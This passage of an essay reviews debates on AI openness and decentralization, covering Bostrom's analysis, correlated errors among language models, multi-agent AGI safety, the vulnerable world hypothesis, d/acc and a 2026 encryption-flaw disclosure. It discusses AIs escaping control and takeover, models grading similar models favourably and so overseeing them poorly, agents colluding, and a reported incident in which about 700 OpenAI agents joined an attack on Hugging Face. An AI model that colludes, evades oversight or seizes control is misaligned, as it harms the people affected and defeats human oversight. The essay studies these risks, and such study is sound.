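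Some safety measures might also weaken an AI for as long as they are in place. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Its owner would need roughly a hundred times as much hardware to match the unsafe AI, which no one in a close race could spare. A large coalition well ahead of everyone else could accept the handicap for a while and look for safety methods that avoid it. If no such methods existed, the coalition might organize enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching a faster, unsafe AI. That would make it a singleton, so in this case safety would require the concentration of power that advocates of openness want to prevent.

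### Who gains power

Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that a close race makes it less likely that a small group will control the future. Openness also makes a singleton less likely, but he did not consider that an advantage. A singleton can be democratic, so someone who opposes rule by a few may still want one. Without one, many independent powers might hold technologies that favour attackers, a danger Bostrom later examined in a separate paper.

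Bostrom also worried about digital minds, AIs whose own welfare might matter. Competing owners would have a reason to keep copying their digital workers until another copy, working as hard as it could, would earn only enough to pay for its hardware and electricity. If one country passed a law to protect such minds, their owners could move the work abroad.

In one situation openness could even help a small group take over. Bostrom illustrated this in a note, with a model he described as too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers who work together finds it at a rate of *rn*. After *y* years, the group's chance of having all the ideas is

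(1 − e<sup>−*rny*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *r* is 0.001, a lone researcher would need a thousand years on average to find a given idea. The table compares that researcher with a group of ten, assuming everyone has ten years.

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher's chance | Chance of a group of ten | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10.5 | 9.6 times |
| 2 | 1 in 10,100 | 1 in 110 | 91 times |
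| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 128,000 | 80,000 times |

When one idea is missing, a group's chance of finding it is almost proportional to the group's size. Each additional missing idea multiplies the group's advantage by 9.6. If every team keeps its work secret, each has to find all five ideas, and small teams have almost no chance. If everyone publishes, the whole field finds the first four together, and any team might then find the fifth.

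If a hundred lone researchers compete with the group of ten and everyone works in secret, the group is about 800 times as likely to succeed as all hundred combined. Once four ideas are public, the lone researchers outnumber the group ten to one, so there is a 91 percent chance that one of them finds the last idea first. That person could take control of the future only if they kept the idea secret, the world already had enough computers to run the AI, and a hard takeoff followed. The danger comes from a team that uses everyone else's published work and then stops publishing.

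The result depends on the ideas being hard to find. If *r* were 0.1, ten researchers would be only about ten times as likely as one to find all five ideas within ten years, though they would probably find them much sooner.

The result can reverse if everyone has the algorithms but AI needs an enormous amount of hardware, because a lone researcher who finds the last missing idea cannot use it. Power then goes to whoever can pay for the computers, or to governments, which can regulate them. Bostrom thought this would keep influence over AI closer to the existing distribution of wealth and political power. He also thought one company was more likely to make a decisive discovery than to own most of the world's computers.

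In 2016, Bostrom did not know whether ideas or hardware would be the bottleneck in AI development. OpenAI's founders discovered in 2017 how much hardware they needed, and the leading companies have since depended on giant data centres. This dependence makes a takeover by someone working in a garage less likely, but it does little for ordinary people, who own almost none of those data centres.

### What to publish, and when

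Bostrom wanted outsiders to help with safety because developers can easily test what their AI can do but get less objective feedback about whether it is safe, which makes wishful thinking more likely to mislead them. Outsiders might correct this, and might care more about safety because they do not profit from the AI's performance. An exceptionally conscientious team could be worse off if it let in less conscientious people, though he warned that most teams will believe they are exceptional.

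Bostrom judged openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about a project's goals and governance, because it helps projects with widely attractive goals and gives rivals less reason to fear them. Openness about capabilities gives governments and the public more time to prepare, but developers may take more risks if they learn that the race is close. The strongest objections apply to openness about code and science.

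Krakovna added that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, because outsiders find it hard to rebuild a system from them alone. Anyone with the complete code of an AGI and enough computing power could run it, and it might copy itself across the internet.

If AGI is far off, today's research will have spread widely before it arrives whether or not developers publish promptly, so a project could publish now and stop when AGI is close. Sutskever had proposed this to his colleagues at OpenAI in January 2016. Bostrom pointed out that a project free to stop sharing at any time has not committed to sharing advanced AI, so its openness may not prevent a monopoly, which was one of the main reasons for openness. A firm commitment would also make the race safer, since teams that expect to benefit even if they lose have less reason to cut precautions. Developers could get some of this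 effect without publishing code, for example by owning shares in one another's companies.

### Whether many AIs would check one another

Altman had told Levy that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. Bostrom examined the related hope that if one AI escaped its controls, others of similar strength would contain it. He considered this a weak argument for openness, even apart from his general concerns about a multipolar world.

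AIs that restrain one another may still harm people. As Bostrom pointed out, competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid species. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AIs to an invasive species, because developers design them to do what people now do. Two countries with nuclear weapons have a reason to bargain while each can destroy the other, but that reason may vanish if one finds a reliable way to win. People would probably be the weaker side in any bargain with superhuman AIs.

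Bostrom also described the strongest version of this hope, in which different developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI could seize control alone or in a coalition, and all would compete for human customers as companies do. But companies compete peacefully because a state enforces the law. Without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever strong coalition they expected to win. The balance of power might also end suddenly if one AI made a technological breakthrough.

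Having several AIs also offers less protection if they share flaws. Five AIs that each have a 10 percent chance of failing to stop an attack would all fail in one attack in 100,000 if their failures were independent, but in one in ten if they all had the same blind spot. Openness makes it easier for laboratories to reuse one another's code, which could spread such a flaw, but it also allows more developers to take part. Bostrom therefore did not conclude whether openness would increase or reduce diversity overall. He added that if having several AIs did help, a single developer might be better at keeping them equally strong, though its AIs would probably be more alike.

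### How similar the models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using 71 models on one public set of tests and 349 on another. In the smaller group, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had been picking among the wrong options at random. In the larger group, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

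Models in the larger group agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often if they had the same architecture, the basic layout of the network. This fits Bostrom's concern about shared designs. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures, so keeping designs secret does not guarantee that models will make different mistakes.

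Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend. They also found that models grading other models favoured those similar to themselves, which would make them poor overseers of those models. For example, one model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate.

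Different AI models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate and have no common bias, averaging their forecasts cuts the mean squared error by 67 percent when their errors are independent, but by only 15 percent when the correlation is 0.77.

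Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, doubt that such agreement proves much. Suppose every model gets the easy half of a test right and the hard half wrong. Any two models then succeed and fail on the same questions, although a calculation from their 50 percent accuracy predicts that their results will match only half the time. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models seemed slightly less alike than chance would predict.

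The correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, hardly any similarity remained, because the calculation treated mistakes that all the models made as evidence of hard questions. The similarity reappeared when they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the shared mistakes came from similar models or hard questions. If every AI misses the same attack, nobody stops it, whatever the reason. But the reason affects the remedy, because variety helps against a flaw in one design but not against an attack that is hard for every kind of AI to detect.

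Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested how much variety helps. They took 38 models' answers to open-ended questions and compressed them in pairs, much as a computer shrinks a file. Two answers that compress better together than apart have patterns in common, which suggests that the models produce text in similar ways. Models that differed more by this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of tests. They then had groups of five models vote. The groups chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

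This gain is modest, and buying from several companies does not ensure it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that three companies hold 80 percent of the market for such models, so one flaw could affect many applications that look independent.

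These studies measure mistakes, not dangerous goals. Two AIs might give the same wrong answers in chemistry but have different goals, or they might have different skills but the same dangerous goal because their developers trained them in similar ways.

### AGI made of many agents

Bostrom was mainly concerned with individual AIs that are very powerful. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider a network of weaker agents that together amount to an AGI. In their example, one agent divides up the work on a financial report, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. Together, the agents can do what none of them could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not notice when such a network became an AGI.

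These agents cooperate instead of restraining one another. Many may be copies of one model, which makes them easier to coordinate but removes the independence that mutual checking requires. They might also collude. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging messages. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that during the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to work independently found one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

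Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate what agents do to one another without understanding how each one reasons. They propose a controlled market that agents can leave only through monitored channels. Each agent would have a registered legal owner and put up a deposit that it would lose if it caused harm. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity that looked dangerous. Bostrom's handicap problem also applies here, on a smaller scale, since safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, and customers may prefer one without them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more.

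Their market would need some central enforcement, much as Bostrom's balance among AIs needed a state. They warn that powerful people, or the network itself, might capture the enforcement system and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Many of the proposed safeguards do not exist yet. A market also has little control over agents that people run outside it, which open weights make easy to do.

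### What Bostrom left undecided

Bostrom gave no probabilities and called his conclusions tentative. He considered losing the option to pause an important drawback of openness and help from outside safety researchers an important benefit, but did not calculate which was larger. On the political problem, he thought a closer race was probably bad for anyone who mainly wants to avoid human extinction or permanent ruin, because losing the chance of a singleton might be catastrophic. A reader who expects a singleton to be a tyranny could accept his account of the effects of openness and reach the opposite conclusion.

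The answer also depends on how much weight future generations get. Almost 1 percent of the world's people die each year, and Bostrom thought that superhuman AI might greatly extend the lives of those who survive until it arrives. Suppose that only people alive today count, and that AI will either save all of them or kill all of them. Delaying it by a year then costs about 1 percent of them their lives, so the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. If future generations count equally, a far smaller reduction is enough, because extinction would also prevent all of them from living. (The calculation is a simplification and is not in the paper.)

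Concern for people alive today also makes a close race more attractive. Bostrom noted that an advanced civilization could be so wealthy that whether a person got any share would matter far more to them than how large the share was. Someone who cares mainly about the present generation might therefore accept a somewhat higher risk of disaster for a better chance that the benefits reach everyone.

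## The vulnerable world hypothesis and proposals for decentralized defence

Bostrom's concern about technologies that favour attackers led to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which he asked what would happen if an invention made mass destruction cheap and easy. He concluded that full protection would require close surveillance of individuals and an authority strong enough to restrain states. Advocates of decentralization want to spread the means of defence instead. Decentralization here concerns how many independent parties hold a dangerous capability, and how many hold the tools to defend against it.

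### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, a metal object and some glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed physics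 departments, some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After the loss of a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people who hid them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb any more.

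In Alexander's story about the Model T bomb, well-meaning people mail the instructions to every household, whereas in Bostrom's story everyone responsible tries to keep the instructions secret and fails. Bostrom's example supports the critics' fear of proliferation, but it also casts doubt on whether secrecy can prevent it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes, and no world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few, the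 "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

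The glass bomb is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still create this kind of vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

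In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have ordinary, selfish reasons to do something devastating. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept missiles on submarines, so neither could safely strike first. If they could have tracked each other's submarines, either might have attacked for fear that the other was about to. Bostrom writes that a race to superintelligent AI could put similar pressure on the leading developer. This danger would remain even if only two states had the technology.

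Type-2b vulnerabilities arise when many people each do slight damage. Bostrom's example is a climate several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide as the real one. He suspects that half the world's people would take part in such a ruinous activity for a private gain of less than 1 percent of their income.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that everyone misjudges. Before the first nuclear test, American scientists correctly calculated that the explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 they predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. In Bostrom's view, a more cautious first developer could help with risks like this only if a crowd of less cautious developers did not follow.

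### Watching everyone

Bostrom doubts that people could or should stop technology in general. He recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This gives people more time, but it does not help if no defence is possible.

Bostrom also considers changing people's motives, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 to 10 percent, because nobody knows how many willing destroyers a disaster would require. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three powers of ten, halving the residual removes log<sub>10</sub>(2)/3 of the risk, or 10 percent. If the scale spans six powers of ten, it removes 5 percent. Halving the number of people with access to the technology would have the same small effect. Restrictions are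 more useful while a technology requires rare skills or equipment. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies should sell synthetic DNA, so that people do not need their own synthesis machines.

General protection against weapons that are easy to make would require what Bostrom calls preventive policing. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI interprets the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Strong global governance would also be needed to stop states from attacking one another and to deal with any state that refused to police its own people.

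Bostrom accepts the objection that such a system could help despots crush rebellions and let an intolerant majority suppress unusual opinions. A world government might also be taken over by a bad ideology and then prevent anyone from trying an alternative. His argument does not require a democratic authority, since he concedes that one dominant superpower would in theory be enough.

Bostrom suggests that the surveillance system could require several independent parties to consent before it operated, and could show officials only the information they legitimately needed. He also warns against waiting for an emergency, because such a system takes years to build, while a blogger might turn a new laboratory result into a recipe for mass destruction within days. The superpowers failed to remove the nuclear threat in several decades, although both accepted that it was real. A careful project begun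 in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if it made a hasty and more brutal one unnecessary. Bostrom thinks the project might still be worthwhile if it increased that risk.

The claim about calm times is the weakest part of this answer. It depends on the careful builders' successors respecting the original limits, yet the system would make those successors very hard to remove. Bostrom quotes a warning that home cameras used lawfully for years would still be there when someone worse took power. Surveillance might also radicalize people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom leaves the final balance open. He claims only that the hypothesis is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the weight of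 this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

### When any one of many can act

People with good intentions can also cause a disaster. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers several people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can start a project that would affect the rest. If each relies on personal judgment, the project goes ahead more often than it should, because the most optimistic person can start it alone. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because nobody else thought the item was worth the price.

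For example, suppose that publishing a certain AI model would do harm, worth −1 on some scale, and that several laboratories could publish it. Each estimates the value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is positive. A single laboratory would publish 16 percent of the time. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. If the five followed a majority vote, the chance of publication would fall to 3 percent.

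Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. The outcome also depends on how the group reaches agreement. If publication had a positive value of +1, five laboratories that followed the majority would publish 97 percent of the time. If any one of them could veto publication, they would publish only 42 percent of the time, because the most pessimistic laboratory could block it.

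*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and argues that people often invoke the curse to stop somebody else's project. The calculation above assumes that the majority is honest and that its members' errors are unrelated. A majority that shares an interest in secrecy may be worse than a dissenter. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author, Howard Morland, argued that secrecy protected the people who made such weapons from criticism. No terrorist is known to have built a hydrogen bomb since, but the article did not supply the materials, which are the hardest part to get. Publishing an AI model's weights would release something closer to the finished product.

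### How fast each holder's risk must fall

The same problem arises with holders who are malicious or careless. If each has a fixed, independent chance of causing a disaster, every new holder raises the chance that at least one does. Advocates of decentralization reply that new holders may also be defenders who detect attacks, repair weaknesses and deter attackers. Each holder's chance of causing a disaster would then fall as the number of holders, *n*, grows. The table shows the total risk under four assumptions.

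| Each holder's chance | 1 holder | 10 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% divided by √*n* | 10% | 27% | 63% |
| 10% divided by *n* | 10% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 10% divided by *n*<sup>1.5</sup> | 10% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

These figures are only an illustration, but the two sides disagree about how quickly each holder's chance falls as holders are added. If it falls in inverse proportion to the number of holders, the total stays near 10 percent. Decentralization reduces the total risk if the chance falls faster than that and increases it if the chance falls more slowly. Advocates therefore need more than evidence that new holders help with defence. If going from one holder to ten cut each one's chance from 10 percent to 2 percent, the total would still rise from 10 to 18 percent.

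The sides may also disagree about the first column. Someone who trusts a single holder might put the risk at 1 percent, while someone who expects a holder without rivals to become careless or tyrannical might put it at 10 percent or more.

### When investment helps the defender

How fast defence improves depends on the kind of attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. It models the attacker's expected success as a function of both sides' investments, so the advantage can change even if their spending grows at the same rate. Some earlier theorists had described the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack could overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million could overcome $2 million.

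One of their models concerns software flaws. A program has *N* flaws, the attackers search hard enough to find *A* of them, and the defenders find *D*, each at random. The attackers can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, so their expected number of usable flaws is

*A*(1 − *D*/*N*).

With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attackers can expect to have 9 they can use. If each side finds 50, they have 25. If each finds 90, they have 9 again, and if each finds all 100, they have none. Extra effort on both sides helps the attackers until each side has found half the flaws, and helps the defenders after that. Attackers who search twice as hard as the defenders do better until the defenders have found every flaw, and then they also have none.

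Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. Small armies leave gaps in the defensive line where an attacker can concentrate its forces, while large enough armies can hold the whole line. The pattern appears under four conditions:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps.
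- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors interfere with one another before they can cover every path to the target. More investment on both sides helps the attacker. If each interceptor stops its missile 80 percent of the time, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a thousand against a thousand produce 200.

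An AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders search. If everyone gets it at once, the result depends on how close the defenders come to finding every flaw. Giving it to defenders first is safer in this model. If they find 75 of the 100 flaws while attackers can find only 10, the attackers have 2.5 usable flaws on average, compared with about 19 if both sides find 75. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would also favour defenders.

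In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an open letter about AI and computer security. Its signatories expected attacks to become more frequent and more complicated in the following months, but also argued that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Both could be true before the halfway point. The model also favours defenders by treating a flaw as harmless once they find it, when in practice someone has to write a repair and millions of people have to install it. It also assumes programmers add no new flaws.

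Garfinkel and Dafoe left biological attacks to later research. The second condition looks hard to meet for these attacks, because defenders cannot prepare a specific vaccine against every germ someone might design. Measures that work against many germs, such as cleaner indoor air, come closer to covering every point.

A shift towards defence may not make states safer at every stage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because peace then requires expensive weapons and wars are large. When attackers have a very strong advantage, wars are more likely but smaller and quicker. This last result is not very reassuring if a single attack could kill billions.

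### A shield that nobody owns

About two years before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann set out a decentralized approach to the same dangers in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute, a Californian organization concerned with advanced technology. They agreed that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. They pointed out that even the huge illegal drug trade survives present surveillance, and that a secret weapons laboratory could use the same criminal channels.

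Peterson and colleagues wanted to avoid giving anyone the power to watch everyone else, because ordinary surveillance from above tends to lead to abuse. Letting citizens watch officials in return would limit the abuse but destroy privacy. The group preferred an automatic network that reveals information to people only when it detects something everyone has agreed should raise an alarm. William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency, started an early version called Thinthread, which kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the September 2001 attacks and later adopted a similar system without those protections.

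This network closely resembles Bostrom's idea of showing officials only what they need. But ThinThread's history supports his critics, because the agency removed the safeguards and kept the surveillance.

Peterson and colleagues go further and propose an "active shield", a network of machines that detect attacks, monitor one another and physically stop any machine that breaks the rules. Its design would be public, and all parties would switch it on at the same time. They write that it would hold an effective monopoly of force. The shield would therefore perform many of the functions of Bostrom's world authority, but no single government would own it.

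Peterson and colleagues acknowledge a serious gap in the plan. They had in mind very advanced nanotechnology, which engineers could probably design in detail long before anyone could build it. That would give the world time to design the shield, but the same knowledge would help people design weapons. Whichever side could build the weapons first might attack before the shield was ready, and even a peaceful state might do so out of fear. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer to this challenge." In Bostrom's terms, this incentive to strike first is a Type-2a vulnerability.

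For AGI, Peterson and colleagues proposed many systems that serve different owners and check one another, much as Altman had in 2015. They pointed to constitutions that divide power among rival institutions. The framers of the US Constitution aimed mainly to prevent tyranny, and accepted that government would be slower as a result. Peterson and colleagues wanted AGI designers to aim mainly to avoid the worst outcomes, without first settling what people ultimately want.

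Unlike Goertzel, they considered a hard takeoff more likely than a slow one. They argued that anyone able to give the first AGI the right goal should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could then distribute the technology widely. But this assumes that the designers have largely solved the control problem and are willing to give up their lead. Slow decisions are also a disadvantage if a takeoff leaves only days to respond.

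They also worried about how people would support themselves after AGI made their skills worthless. They suggested giving everyone an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources in space. This would spread wealth as well as control, though the shares would have value only if the AGIs and their owners respected property rights.

### Building secure computers first

The shield and the network of AGIs both depend on computers that nobody can break into. Peterson and colleagues noted that researchers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One of these gives each program access only to what it needs, so a hacked program can do less damage. seL4, an operating system core, has a mathematical proof of its security, and a team of professional attackers failed to break it. If such a proof is sound, it holds no matter how intelligent the attacker is. If people rebuilt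 the world's software this way before AGI arrived, an AGI could not hack it.

The main obstacle is that few people want to pay for this. Peterson and colleagues estimated that customers reject security measures that slow a computer by even 3 percent. They expected a major attack to make companies spend more on familiar methods that don't work. A proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as described, so a manufacturer could defeat it by hiding a trap door in the chip.

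Peterson and colleagues hoped secure software would grow out of blockchains, where thieves quickly exploit weak programs. In 2016 a thief took $60 million from an investment fund that ran on the blockchain Ethereum. Most participants then adopted a new version of Ethereum that reversed the theft. Peterson and colleagues called this a terrible precedent because it overrode the system's own rules. The reversal also showed that a decentralized network can respond to an emergency, although a majority might later rewrite the rules for a bad reason.

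### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave the decentralized approach its best-known form. In November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his position d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), observed that it combines ideas that people often think are in tension.

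Like Bostrom, Buterin wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. He also wants them to spread power instead of letting a small elite decide what is good for everyone. Bostrom's freedom tags might protect people from attackers, but they wouldn't spread power. A free program that designed viruses would spread power, but it would be dangerous rather than protective. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin lists technologies that he thinks meet both requirements, including open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and cryptographic proofs that confirm a fact about someone's identity without revealing the rest. He compares the society he wants to democratic Switzerland and contrasts it with rule by medieval lords who protected people from inside their castles.

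These measures, such as cleaner air, don't require a world government or trust in a ruler, and they would be useful even if Bostrom's hypothesis were false. But Buterin's optimism rests partly on problems such as smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, which technology caused and later helped to solve. People had years to respond to each of these, and an engineered disease or a hard takeoff might leave far less time. Companies also earn little from some kinds of protection, because a person who avoids an infection also protects others, who pay nothing for it.

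By January 2025 Buterin had added a fallback in case defence developed too slowly. He would first make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he proposed a "soft pause", which ChainCatcher (2025) summarized as the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent through controls on industrial hardware. The pause would last a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI machines would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. One set of signatures would work for all machines, so the bodies could not shut down one company and spare another.

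If the available computing power doubled every year, a 90 percent cut would set it back a little over three years, and a 99 percent cut almost seven. But developers would still have their trained models and could run them on the remaining machines. Goertzel's chokepoint also matters here, because the pause would fail if people could build AGI on home computers.

Buterin accepts the soft pause, a form of central control, as a last resort. It would give its operators much less power than Bostrom's surveillance system would, because they could stop machines but not read anyone's messages. They could still threaten to stop the machines for political reasons, and by 2025 the AI industry was important enough for such a threat to matter. Like Bostrom's system, the soft pause would have to be in place before the emergency. The two men disagree more about how much emergency power the world needs than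 about whether it needs any.

### The encryption flaws of December 2026

Recent events offer a small test of these arguments. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

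Anthropic and OpenAI said the public faced no immediate threat from the encryption flaws their models had found, and urged everyone to switch to newer encryption standards that use different mathematics. Both companies brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), an NSA notice three days earlier had called the discoveries a significant threat, while a statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat.

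Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication let researchers study them while giving criminals little to exploit. The findings Anthropic withheld in December concerned cryptography in current use.

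Critics of decentralization can point out that restraint worked better because only two companies had to withhold the methods. Both did, which gives defenders some time to switch. If a hundred groups had held models this capable, a single group that wanted fame, money or chaos could have published or used the methods, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that even a well-meaning group might have. The companies also promised stronger safeguards against their models helping people develop such attacks, but they could not enforce those safeguards on weights that others had already downloaded.

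Advocates can reply that two discoveries within a few months suggest that a third will follow. In Bostrom's story, others could likewise have rediscovered Szilard's secret. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs," but did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Other laboratories will probably find those weaknesses too if the companies' findings matched, and many more may remain undiscovered if they did not.

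For now, two companies and the officials they consult know which cryptographic systems are weak, and everyone else has to trust them. The Rupture Brief calls this knowledge a "private holding". It could help an intelligence agency read other countries' messages, although nobody has shown that any agency has used it that way. Outsiders cannot check the claim that there is no immediate threat, or tell which of their systems to replace first. The remedy fits the decentralized approach fairly well, because the new standards are public, anyone can test them, and each organization that adopts them protects itself without joining a surveillance system.

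The case weakens one of the hopes of Peterson and colleagues. A sound proof about software holds against any attacker, but most practical cryptography depends on the unproved belief that certain mathematical problems are hard, which greater intelligence can overturn. Blockchains also depend on cryptography. The Rupture Brief notes that Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves, and that the joint statement does not say whether these are affected. Buterin's defensive technologies and Goertzel's network would need replacements ready in case an AI broke the cryptography they use.

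How well secrecy works depends on whether defenders replace the weak encryption before someone else discovers its weaknesses. Suppose every other capable laboratory has a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of finding them in any given month. One such laboratory would have a 52 percent chance of finding them within seven months, roughly the time Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed for replacing their own encryption. Three laboratories would have an 89 percent chance between them. Having fewer capable laboratories would give defenders more time, but a small bank or hospital may need much longer than Anthropic or OpenAI to switch. Switching also can't protect weakly encrypted messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

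## Open-weight language models, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep the encryption flaws to themselves because they controlled the models that had found them. Other developers have been giving away the weights of capable language models since 2023, which is the closest thing yet to a real trial of decentralization. Decentralization here means that many people possess a trained model, though far fewer can build one because training still takes a large data centre. None of the models released so far is an AGI.

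### How the trial began

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to download the weights on the forum 4chan. By mid-March, a programmer had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop, and a Stanford group had turned the smallest into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. In June, two US senators asked Meta to account for the leak. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

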